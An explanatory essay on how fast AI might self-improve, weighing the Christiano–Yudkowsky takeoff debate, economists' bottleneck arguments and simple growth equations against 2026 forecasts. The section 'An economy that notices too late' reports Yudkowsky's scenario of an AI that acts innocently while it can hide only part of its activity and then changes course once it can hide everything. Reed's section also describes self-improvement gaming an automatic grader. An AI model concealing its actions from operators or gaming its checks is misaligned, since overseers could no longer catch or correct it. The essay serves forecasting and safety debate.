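In 2018 Christiano proposed a way to tell who was right. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. The test is therefore whether the economy will spend several years growing at an unprecedented rate before it speeds up further.

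Smooth hyperbolic growth passes the test, which requires output to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. If output is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date of the singularity, it doubles between eight and four years before *T*, and its first one-year doubling begins two years before *T*. An economy fails the test if it grows at 3% a year until an AI rebuilds the planet in two weeks.

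Christiano stressed that a "slow" takeoff would mean AI changing the world sooner, because weaker systems would have large effects before the powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky found this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later, counting from today, even if they expect them earlier relative to superintelligence. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen has since listed "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts he wishes carried less weight in AI safety, and he cites Christiano's test as one of several meanings of the terms.

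The test also differs from the crossover argument in that it measures economic output rather than research. In the table, AI contributes only about a sixteenth as much as human researchers four years before the singularity. For output to double over those four years, AI that weak at research would already have to be transforming farms, factories and offices. Christiano did expect weak AI to be very profitable, but the algebra doesn't depend on that economic claim.

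Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined the two questions in a detailed 2023 model in which investment, chips, software and automation all affected one another. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it. He built the model when AI still did little AI research, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

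### Engines and nuclear piles

In his 2021 replies, Yudkowsky argued against the idea that a nearly finished AI would be nearly as powerful as a finished one. He pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. A reader of the exchange illustrated his view with a steam locomotive missing one vital part. People can push it at perhaps one kilometre an hour. Once somebody fits the part, it accelerates to a hundred without ever cruising at twenty.

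Another reader answered that steam engines had developed gradually. The earliest were so weak and wasteful that they were useful only as pumps, and it took generations of improvements before one could move its own weight. Christiano similarly distinguished a single project from the best work in the field. An individual AI project may well do nothing until somebody fixes one thing, and he expected this to happen all the time. The leading projects have already found the easy fixes, so he expected their progress to be much smoother.

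I would be wrong to leave the locomotive there, however: a crude first version can still have an enormous effect.

The first atomic bombs were primitive compared with later ones, but each destroyed a city. How much a prototype can do depends on the physics, or for AI, the computer science, not on how far it falls short of its successors.

Yudkowsky again pointed to the nuclear pile and its threshold at *k* = 1. But a pile below the threshold still multiplies the neutrons it gets from a steady outside source. It multiplies them by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. For AI, the outside source is human researchers. An AI with a *k* of 0.5 would turn each human improvement into two. Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky to imagine such a system, one that makes people and AI together twice as good at AI research.

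Progress should therefore pass through a stage at double the human pace before the loop can sustain itself. Yudkowsky replied that such stages always exist but may last only an hour. The formula doesn't give the length of the stage, which depends on how fast *k* rises, and the people adding chips and ideas partly control that. Fermi's team spent about two weeks stacking their pile and measured its rising neutron multiplication as they went.

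### Chimpanzees

Christiano regarded the comparison with chimpanzees as the best argument against his view. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have brains similar to those of humans but nothing like 10% of the human effect on the planet. If the AI just before the powerful one is like a chimpanzee, it will be almost useless, and a fast takeoff becomes likely.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving descendants in a forest, not for usefulness, and that the ability to do science arose later in their human relatives almost by accident. Engineers, however, routinely select AI for usefulness. If a little general reasoning makes an AI much more useful, they will develop it early, while it is still weak and clumsy, rather than discover it by accident at the end.

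Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said it gives reasons why AI might differ from evolution, then assumes that the difference produces a smooth curve. He concluded from the apes only that there is at least one possible design for a mind where a small change opens up a huge range of new abilities. Evolution made that change with relatively few genes, so engineers might find it too.

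Both points can be true. Developers select AI for usefulness, so even weak AI is likely to be worth having, and this has happened. In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, which Christiano considered still not useful. He predicted "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, which would greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two. Programmers got the assistants in roughly the order Christiano described. That counts against comparing a nearly finished AI to a chimpanzee, but a later design change could still open up abilities as suddenly as language and culture did for people.

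### An economy that notices too late

Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at its trend rate of about 5% a year, "and then everybody falls over dead". He thought weak AI could be useful, but that people would not let it do much. A company could already design a vaccine in a day, then spend years getting permission to sell it. Planning law would hold back cheaper houses, and regulators would hold back better aircraft. An AI capable enough to raise output despite these obstacles would also be capable enough to be dangerous.

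Christiano replied with a list of things to build, such as solar panels, robots, mining equipment and semiconductors, and said it was improbable that every country would refuse to allow them. But he also said the conversation had mainly shown him that Yudkowsky could believe in a model that comes out of nowhere and ends the world without believing in one that appears just as suddenly and earns a great deal of money.

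This reply weakens the output test more than the crossover argument. When adoption is slow, economic statistics alone can miss fast progress. But AI companies can use their own models without waiting for permits, so they still go through the crossover at the pace the algebra predicts.

Yudkowsky gave a more disturbing reason why steady progress might look sudden from outside. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators might catch it, but that reason would disappear once it could hide everything. Its ability to hide might improve smoothly from 95% to 100%, perhaps in two hours, while its behaviour changed completely. Christiano's argument limits how fast AI improves at the crossover, but not how fast an AI might change what it does with its abilities.

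### What Christiano expects now

Christiano is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and his forecasts have become much more urgent. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". Two months later he gave three public lectures in Toronto, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He told the audience that the risk of an AI takeover was high within three years and meaningful within six to twelve months.

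In the second lecture, Christiano said that progress could not continue at its current pace indefinitely, but that he saw no evidence it would slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He pointed to mathematics, where AI had produced more advances in October than the whole previous decade had, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. But it also attracts more money, because the AI companies badly want to automate it.

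In two months he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, though Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he was relying on low-confidence data. He also cited a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours each. A year before, AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and by November they did around 40%.

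In an interview published the following week, Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said the data were consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled in six to twelve months, even after diminishing returns and shortages of computing power (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He thought ten years of progress might fit into one, and said the most obvious way he had been wrong was that things had moved "way faster than I anticipated".

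The forecasts fit the crossover model rather well, so accepting them doesn't mean conceding the argument to Yudkowsky. In the table, the ten doublings from the crossover onwards take just under twelve months, while people alone would need ten years. A doubled pace would also mark the crossover if AI were responsible for the whole increase. It probably isn't, since the evaluation group METR, as thezvi reports, credits AI with perhaps 80% of a speed-up at Anthropic to about twice the historical rate. In the additive formula, that makes AI's contribution about two thirds of the contribution from everything else. Under the table's assumptions, the crossover is then four months away and the singularity sixteen.

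This is a toy calculation, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up would put the singularity anywhere from eleven months to nearly two and a half years away. But someone who believed the 2021 model could reach a one-in-three chance within a year after learning that the crossover was close. Christiano has changed the date but kept the shape of the curve he described to Yudkowsky, with a human-paced approach and a very fast final year.

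Christiano's prediction about world output looks less likely to come true. No four-year doubling has begun, and one that began today would not finish until the end of 2030. If superintelligence arrives within a year, the prediction can come true only if the world economy then takes several more years to reach its first one-year doubling. That could happen if factories and governments slow adoption enough, but Christiano had expected the economy to be growing very fast well before superintelligence arrived.

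## The case that bottlenecks keep progress near a human pace for decades

Goetz asked only about "the first year or decade". Other sceptics expect AI to stay on the human timescale for much longer, and most of them think highly of AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then quickly go far beyond it.

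Ordinary exponential growth would not produce an intelligence explosion. Intelligence that grew 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty. An explosion needs a growth rate that keeps rising for a long time, and Thorstad points out that this kind of growth often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite by 2026. Population growth has since slowed, and there are now about eight billion people.

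### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the last ones can take weeks. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever is working on them.

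His most relevant example is the computer chip. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors, the progress made per unit of research, fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held because companies did about eighteen times as much research.

Thorstad uses this record against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who based a model of hyperbolic growth on the assumption that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of machines every eighteen months. He also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent designs. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the very beginning, when the easy discoveries had not yet been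 made, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

He is right that effort wasn't constant, but an eighteen-fold decline over 43 years is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose Yudkowsky's engineers, who run on the chips they design, take two years for their first doubling. If later doublings were no harder, the engineers' speed would become infinite after four years. If each doubling were 14% harder than the last, the next two would take about fourteen months and eight months, and the speed would become infinite after four years and eight months. Progress would slow down only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last.

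Those engineers never have to build a factory. Thorstad would also deny that doubling the computing power makes anyone twice as good at research. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in areas such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

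Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the units. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. A laboratory with twice the chips can also run twice as many AI researchers, however intelligent each one is. Research output wouldn't double, because much of their work would overlap, but the chip industry's record would imply a slowdown only if output rose by less than 14%.

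### Everything waits for the slowest task

Research might also stop accelerating because one part of it can't go any faster. Thorstad takes this argument from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. For the same reason, research could go only ten times as fast while people still did a tenth of it.

More generally, if a share *h* of the work stays at a human pace and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times as fast.

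| Share of work at a human pace | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly | Shortest time for ten years' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 5 years |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 1 year |
| 2% | 8.5 | 33.6 | 50 | about 10 weeks |
| None | 10 | 100 | no limit | no minimum |

The column for instant work gives an upper limit, and progress below a high limit can still be very fast. Governments would struggle to keep up with a decade of AI research every year, let alone one every ten weeks. For bottlenecks to hold research to within twice its present pace, people have to keep doing half of the work.

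Economists call the slow tasks weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the American economy. Its results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra output from one task makes up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if some tasks produce unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3 and calculate that output would rise by about 18% if machines became infinitely productive at half of the work people are now paid for, which is worth a third of the economy.

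That number is very sensitive to the elasticity. Suppose machines did nine-tenths of the economy's work with infinite productivity. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would rise 2.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.3, tenfold with 0.5, and a thousandfold with 0.75. The formula also assumes that people replaced by machines do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining tenth of the work and did it equally well, output would rise 27-fold, instead of 2.7-fold, with an elasticity of 0.3.

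Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, letting machines take over tasks in research as well as production. They asked ChatGPT how quickly machines have taken over tasks since 1950, and call this their "heroic measurement". If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that faster scenario, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

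Jones accepts that AI has improved very rapidly and will continue to, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links. Forecasts also differ on timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth at 30% or more by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario at the time, mainly because its author expects machines to take over tasks sooner.

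Slow growth would not necessarily be safe. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing the risks forward. Nearly all of an economy's links must improve before growth speeds up, but someone with an AI that is superb at software engineering could do great harm by breaking just one, such as the financial system.

### "A billion little bottlenecks"

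In 2023, economist Matt Clancy and research scientist Tamay Besiroglu debated in *The Great Inflection* what would happen once AI could do most or all of the work people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for a decade or more. Besiroglu put the probability at 65%, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

Clancy described a version of Aghion, Jones and Jones's model in which inventors must complete a huge number of tasks, as on an assembly line. If machines do half of them instantly, nothing speeds up at first, because everyone still waits for the other half. Once the displaced workers retrain, twice as many people work on each remaining task, and progress goes twice as fast. If machines instead take over 1% of the tasks each year while every task becomes 1% harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%, roughly its rate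 throughout the twentieth century.

When Kurzweil suggested something similar about chips, Yudkowsky asked why two such rates should match. In Clancy's model, they don't need to match closely. If machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1%, the pace of invention would rise by about 1% a year and take about seventy years to double. People could easily keep up with progress even if the rates were far from balanced. Progress would leave the human timescale only if machines began taking over tasks many times faster.

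Past machines each took over a small part of production, and companies had to reorganise around them. Besiroglu expected that AI able to do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once, and that companies could multiply it by buying more chips. He thought output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. He also expected investors to put more money into automating those tasks as they became scarce and expensive.

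Clancy answered that investors have always had this incentive. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, wages rose, companies spent far more on research, and the growth rate stayed the same. He expected AI to meet "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take a season to grow, drug companies have to run trials, plumbers need licences, and people like to see other people on stage. No single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but he thought that together they might.

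Some of these delays look easier to shorten than others. Besiroglu suggested that a company could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of testing one a year, and that better simulations might replace some tests. Clancy found such replies speculative. They are, but so is the assumption that nobody will find a way around the many obstacles when the rewards are enormous.

Clancy also conceded that some industries might see explosive progress. Their products would become cheap and count for little in economic statistics, which slower industries would come to dominate. This is a good reason to expect moderate economic growth. But AI research could be one of the explosive industries, in which case AI would outpace people even if Clancy was right about the economy.

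### Workers that come from a factory

The economists' historical evidence comes from machines that did some jobs and left the rest to people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this evidence misleads them about AI that could do what ambitious adults do, such as found companies, learn new jobs and operate robots. Economists tend to treat such an AI as capital, like a better lathe, when in most respects it would be more like a worker.

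*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from two well-supported principles. One is that labour keeps its value as a population grows, because people find new things to do. The other is that a product gets cheaper as demand for it grows, because manufacturers expand and learn. AGI would be both labour and a product. While its price is high, manufacturers would profit from making more of it, and while its price is low, people would profit from putting it to new uses. Byrnes concludes that supply and demand would keep driving each other up, and the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. Economists find such a figure absurd, but he argues that they can't reject it and keep both principles.

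Later in the year, *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) compared this economy to a cyanobacterium, a sort of automatic factory that can copy itself in a day. A commenter objected that scarce resources would hold such growth back. Byrnes replied that people or AIs would redesign products to avoid whatever was scarce, and that intelligence needs no rare materials, since brains use none. The commenter agreed that engineers could solve these problems, but named electricity and chips as likely constraints and said that the slowest input would still set the pace. Evolution took a very long time to develop brains, and knowing that a substitute is possible doesn't tell us how long engineers would need to develop one.

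In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in Byrnes's account, growth explodes once machines can do every task, because a weak link slows growth only while AI can't do that task. The ceilings in the table also disappear at that point. Besiroglu argued that a long-lasting bottleneck could make the eventual burst of growth larger, since all the productivity it had held back would arrive at once. Weak links can therefore keep AI near a human pace for decades only if AI remains unable to do some important tasks for that long.

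### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI will change the world slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. A company develops a model, someone builds a useful product with it, users learn what to do with the product, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and the last is often the slowest. Air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In a set of slides on the same thesis, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to unfold "over decades".

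As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after companies released AI models that reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. But they add that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right kind of model automatically. One product update made a change that users had been slow to make themselves, but air traffic control will probably take longer to change.

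Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI could reach superintelligence by improving itself, because a better technical design would not remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, producing systems that can do what Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible.

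Each side assumes its own answer about self-improvement, and slow adoption can't show which is right. A company may use its new AI in its own research immediately, even if a hospital takes a decade to adopt it. The hospital's delay would slow that research only if the company needed something from the hospital.

### The need for practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that a self-improving AI would keep to a human timescale. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that a superintelligence able to do everything would quickly follow. He thinks AI systems get good at what they can practise. Programmers have put vast amounts of their work online, but for most jobs there is only writing about the work. Training an AI on such writing, he says, is like teaching it chess from commentary without showing it any games.

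More efficient learning wouldn't solve this, because the records an AI would need to learn from don't exist. Reed doesn't think AIs could simulate the missing practice either, because they would have no reliable way to check their results. He cites a well-known programming test in which the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. An AI that improved itself against such tests might keep raising its scores without getting much better at the work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed adds that in business and politics, the necessary information doesn't exist until customers or voters respond to something new.

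Reed's theory fits the recent advances in mathematics that Christiano described, since an AI can practise mathematics entirely inside a data centre. The rapid progress on freelance jobs that Christiano mentioned fits less well, although companies may have achieved it by collecting practice material for one kind of job after another, as Reed would expect.

Practice could also go faster than Reed suggests. A million copies of an AI that each worked for a day would together gain more than 2,700 years of experience, and they might be able to share it. But they would still have to wait for slow results, such as which campaign wins an election.

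Even if Reed is right, some kinds of FOOM remain possible. He makes an exception for programming, where AI companies can supply the practice themselves, and he grants that AI may take over AI research. An AI could become far better than people at both while remaining a poor negotiator. Whether it could then do serious harm depends on how much negotiating that would require.

### Stalled or merely slow

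Yudkowsky's keyhole argument allows for an AI that stalls, so only steady progress at a human pace would contradict it. Thorstad is the sceptic who comes closest to predicting a flatline. He expects declines in research productivity to compound over many rounds of self-improvement until growth slows, which resembles Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle". But he thinks the declines may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond what we know, and he doesn't say how slow progress would become.

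Most of the others predict steady progress. Clancy expects growth to accelerate, but not explosively. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* treats self-improvement as real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. Reed expects superintelligence to arrive gradually as companies put AI to work throughout the economy, and thinks the world will almost certainly be unrecognisable in fifty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect decades of change, but they are mainly predicting how society will use AI, so their forecast could come true even if AI itself improved very quickly.

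Jones and Tonetti challenge the keyhole argument most directly. They simulate three futures. In one, people must always do some of the tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year. In another, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the last, machines take over every task and growth explodes. If AI continues the historical pattern, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth could stay at a human pace for that long even if it eventually explodes.

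Yudkowsky could reply that this is an economy full of people, whereas he was writing about an AI that improves itself. The 75-year estimate also assumes that machines take over tasks about as fast as they have since 1950. At the computer industry's rate, the explosion comes in just over thirty years. Neither rate reflects much experience of AI that can do research.

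## How wide the range between stalling and exploding is

Goetz had asked for equations with numbers in them, and one short equation covers most of the cases that he and Yudkowsky were arguing about:

*dI/dt* = *m* × *I^p*

Here *I* is the AI's capability, which starts at 1, and *dI/dt* is how fast it is rising. The rate *m* is the speed of improvement at the start. The exponent *p* measures how strongly greater capability speeds up further improvement. If *p* is 0, greater capability has no effect on the speed of improvement, so capability grows in a straight line. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential, as with the reinvested bond. If *p* is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, as Moravec found.

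The table sets *m* at 0.69, so capability initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year. The third column shows how long a doubling would take at the growth rate reached by year ten.

| *p* | Capability after ten years | Doubling time by then | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 7.9 years | never |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4.5 years | never |
| 0.9 | 194 | 1.7 years | never |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 year | never |
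| 1.1 | 135,000 | 3.7 months | after 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | already infinite | none | after 2.9 years |

Yudkowsky is right about the very long run, because growth stays exponential forever only if *p* is exactly 1, which is very unlikely. But the AI with a *p* of 1.1 spends its first ten years at a pace that people could follow before it goes FOOM, and Goetz was asking about those years.

### How near to 1 is near enough

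The doubling time in this equation changes by the same amount every year, 0.69 × (1 − *p*) years. At a *p* of 1.1 it shrinks by about 25 days a year, and at 1.5 by about four months a year. This makes it easy to calculate the width of the range between stalling and exploding, once someone defines what pace people can follow.

Suppose people can keep up with an AI that doubles its capability no faster than once a month, and suppose an AI that needs more than ten years to double counts as stalled. (The second limit is generous to Yudkowsky, since it counts a lot of slow but real progress as a flatline.) If the AI starts with a doubling time of one year, these values of *p* keep it between the two limits:

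| Time on the human timescale | Range of *p* |
|---|---|
| 10 years | −0.30 to 1.13 |
| 30 years | 0.57 to 1.04 |
| 100 years | 0.87 to 1.01 |
| For ever | exactly 1 |

The range between stalling and exploding is wide over a decade but tiny over a century. Most of it is on the slow side, because an AI with diminishing returns can take a long time to stall.

*Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* raises the puzzle of why Yudkowsky thinks a soft takeoff is possible only within a very narrow range, while Christiano and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris seem to think that mathematical models usually produce one. Much of the puzzle goes away if they mean different things by "soft". Christiano counts a hyperbolic curve with a slow start as a slow takeoff, and such curves are easy to produce, whereas Yudkowsky's narrow range includes only curves that never explode.

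### The rate has no special value

One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post called the choice between flatline and FOOM a false dichotomy. He pointed out that *m* can take any value in the exponential case, and that no value marks a boundary between fast and slow. He asked why Yudkowsky didn't just estimate *m*.

The objection is fair, but it helps Goetz less than it seems to. If *m* is high enough, even an AI with strongly diminishing returns can leave everyone behind before those returns slow it much. If *m* is ten times higher, everything in the first table happens ten times sooner. The AI with a *p* of 1.1 then reaches infinity after 17 months, and even the one with a *p* of 0.5, which keeps slowing down, improves 20-fold in its first year. If *m* is a hundred times higher, that 20-fold improvement takes five weeks.

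A low *m* gives people more time. At a tenth of the original rate, even a *p* of 1.5 gives them 29 years. So a decade at a human pace needs a *p* not far above 1 and a slow enough start. If the crossover argument is right, the start would be slow, because the pace would be only twice the human rate when AI's contribution equals people's.

### What makes a range unlikely

Yudkowsky called the keyhole unlikely because it is small. Astronomers can make that inference about an asteroid only because they also know roughly how wrong their predicted path could be. An asteroid is very unlikely to pass through a keyhole a kilometre wide if the prediction could be off by a million kilometres, but it is certain to do so if the predicted path runs through the middle and could be off by only ten metres. Yudkowsky had no such estimate of the spread of possible values for *p*, so he could not infer a probability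 from the keyhole's size.

If *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the table above puts the chance of staying on the human timescale at about 57% for ten years, 24% for thirty years and 7% for a century. This assumption supports Goetz on the first decade and Yudkowsky on the long run.

But nothing justifies the assumption, and it doesn't even survive a change of units. Suppose a second researcher measures the same AI on a scale that is the tenth root of the first. Nothing about the AI has changed, and if it becomes infinite, it does so on the same date. Yet a *p* of 0.9 on the first scale is 0 on the second, and 1.1 becomes 2. A range that looked like a sliver now covers everything from a straight line to a hyperbola. No natural unit of intelligence exists to settle which researcher is right, so "a narrow range of *p*" means little by itself. (Whether *p* is above or below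 1 does survive this change of scale.)

A system can also stay in a small range because something holds it there. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest that people might put up barriers when AI progress seems too fast and take them down when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. This would work only if people noticed in time and could agree to act, and the pandemic offers only partial reassurance that they would.

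Yudkowsky could answer that he never needed a formal distribution, only the observation that nothing in particular pushes *p* towards 1. That is a reasonable starting point for someone with no data, but some data is now available.

### Why the curves don't give the answer

The obvious way to find *p* is to plot AI progress and see which curve fits. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, at around the time in 2024 when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering.

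Overall, a pair of straight lines fitted those three measures best, one for the older models and one two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. One of the measures is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The researchers plotted it on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line there means exponential growth. On that reading, *m* jumped and *p* stayed at 1. But several steadily accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and the researchers concluded that they could not determine a growth rate. With only a few years of data, a hyperbola looks much like one exponential followed by a faster one.

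Newer data show a sharper break. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave figures for how badly the company's models predict a fixed set of text, where lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki credits a model at about 0.76 with OpenAI's run of mathematical results, and expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

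That startling change doesn't show that *p* is above 1, because the equation describes an AI improving through its own efforts, and OpenAI was also adding people and chips. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Estimating *p* requires separating what researchers put in from what they get out.

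### Software doublings per doubling of research

Eth and Davidson do this with a number they call *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research done on it doubles. Software has doubled in quality when it can do the same work with half the computing power, or when it can do as much extra work as the saved computing power would have made possible.

They explain the idea with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. The second doubling then takes a month and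 a half, the third takes just over a month, and the infinite series of doublings is complete after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, which is the same threshold as for Yudkowsky's chip engineers.

The link to the growth law takes three steps. Let *S* be the quality of the software and *E* the total research done so far.

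1. By the definition of *r*, *S* is proportional to *E^r*, so *E* is proportional to *S*^(1/*r*).
2. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, twice the software means twice the research effort, so *E* grows at a rate proportional to *S*.
3. Putting these together, *S* grows at a rate proportional to *S*^(2 − 1/*r*).

So *p* = 2 − 1/*r*. When *r* is 1, *p* is 1 and growth is exactly exponential. When *r* is 0.5, growth follows a straight line, and when *r* is 2, *p* is 1.5.

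Before any AI does research, researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates by Epoch's researchers for five fields.

| Field | *r* | Implied *p* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | 119% |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 1.09 | 94% |
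| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 | 82% |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 | 1.38 | 77% |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 | 61% |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI. Its estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a gentle slowdown and an explosion. The estimate relies on a count of researchers in the field, which is a crude measure of effort, and it covers the computing power needed to train a system but not to run one.

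Eth and Davidson then adjust the figure for things it leaves out. Improvements made after the main training can multiply the gains, which might double *r*. New abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers made all this progress while their supply of chips was growing, so they cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for an AI with a fixed supply. Each adjustment is a judgement, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

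In the growth law, an *r* of 0.5 to 2 corresponds to a *p* of 0 to 1.5. If an AI starts with a one-year doubling time, people can follow its progress for a decade as long as *r* is below about 1.15, which covers a good part of the range. But Eth and Davidson expect a faster start. They think software now doubles about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two because a company could run so many copies of its AI. With an initial doubling time of one month and an *r* of 2, growth reaches infinity in about three months.

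Even their fizzle is very different from a flatline. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in under a year, then only about fourfold in the second year. Yudkowsky's classification would count this AI as having petered out, though people who lived through the first year would probably describe it differently.

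### Faster progress, from more than research

In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on how fast AI software improves. Earlier estimates of *r* had relied on a figure of about threefold a year, meaning that a developer needs a third as much computing power each year to train an equally capable model. Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that his estimate might change from day to day.

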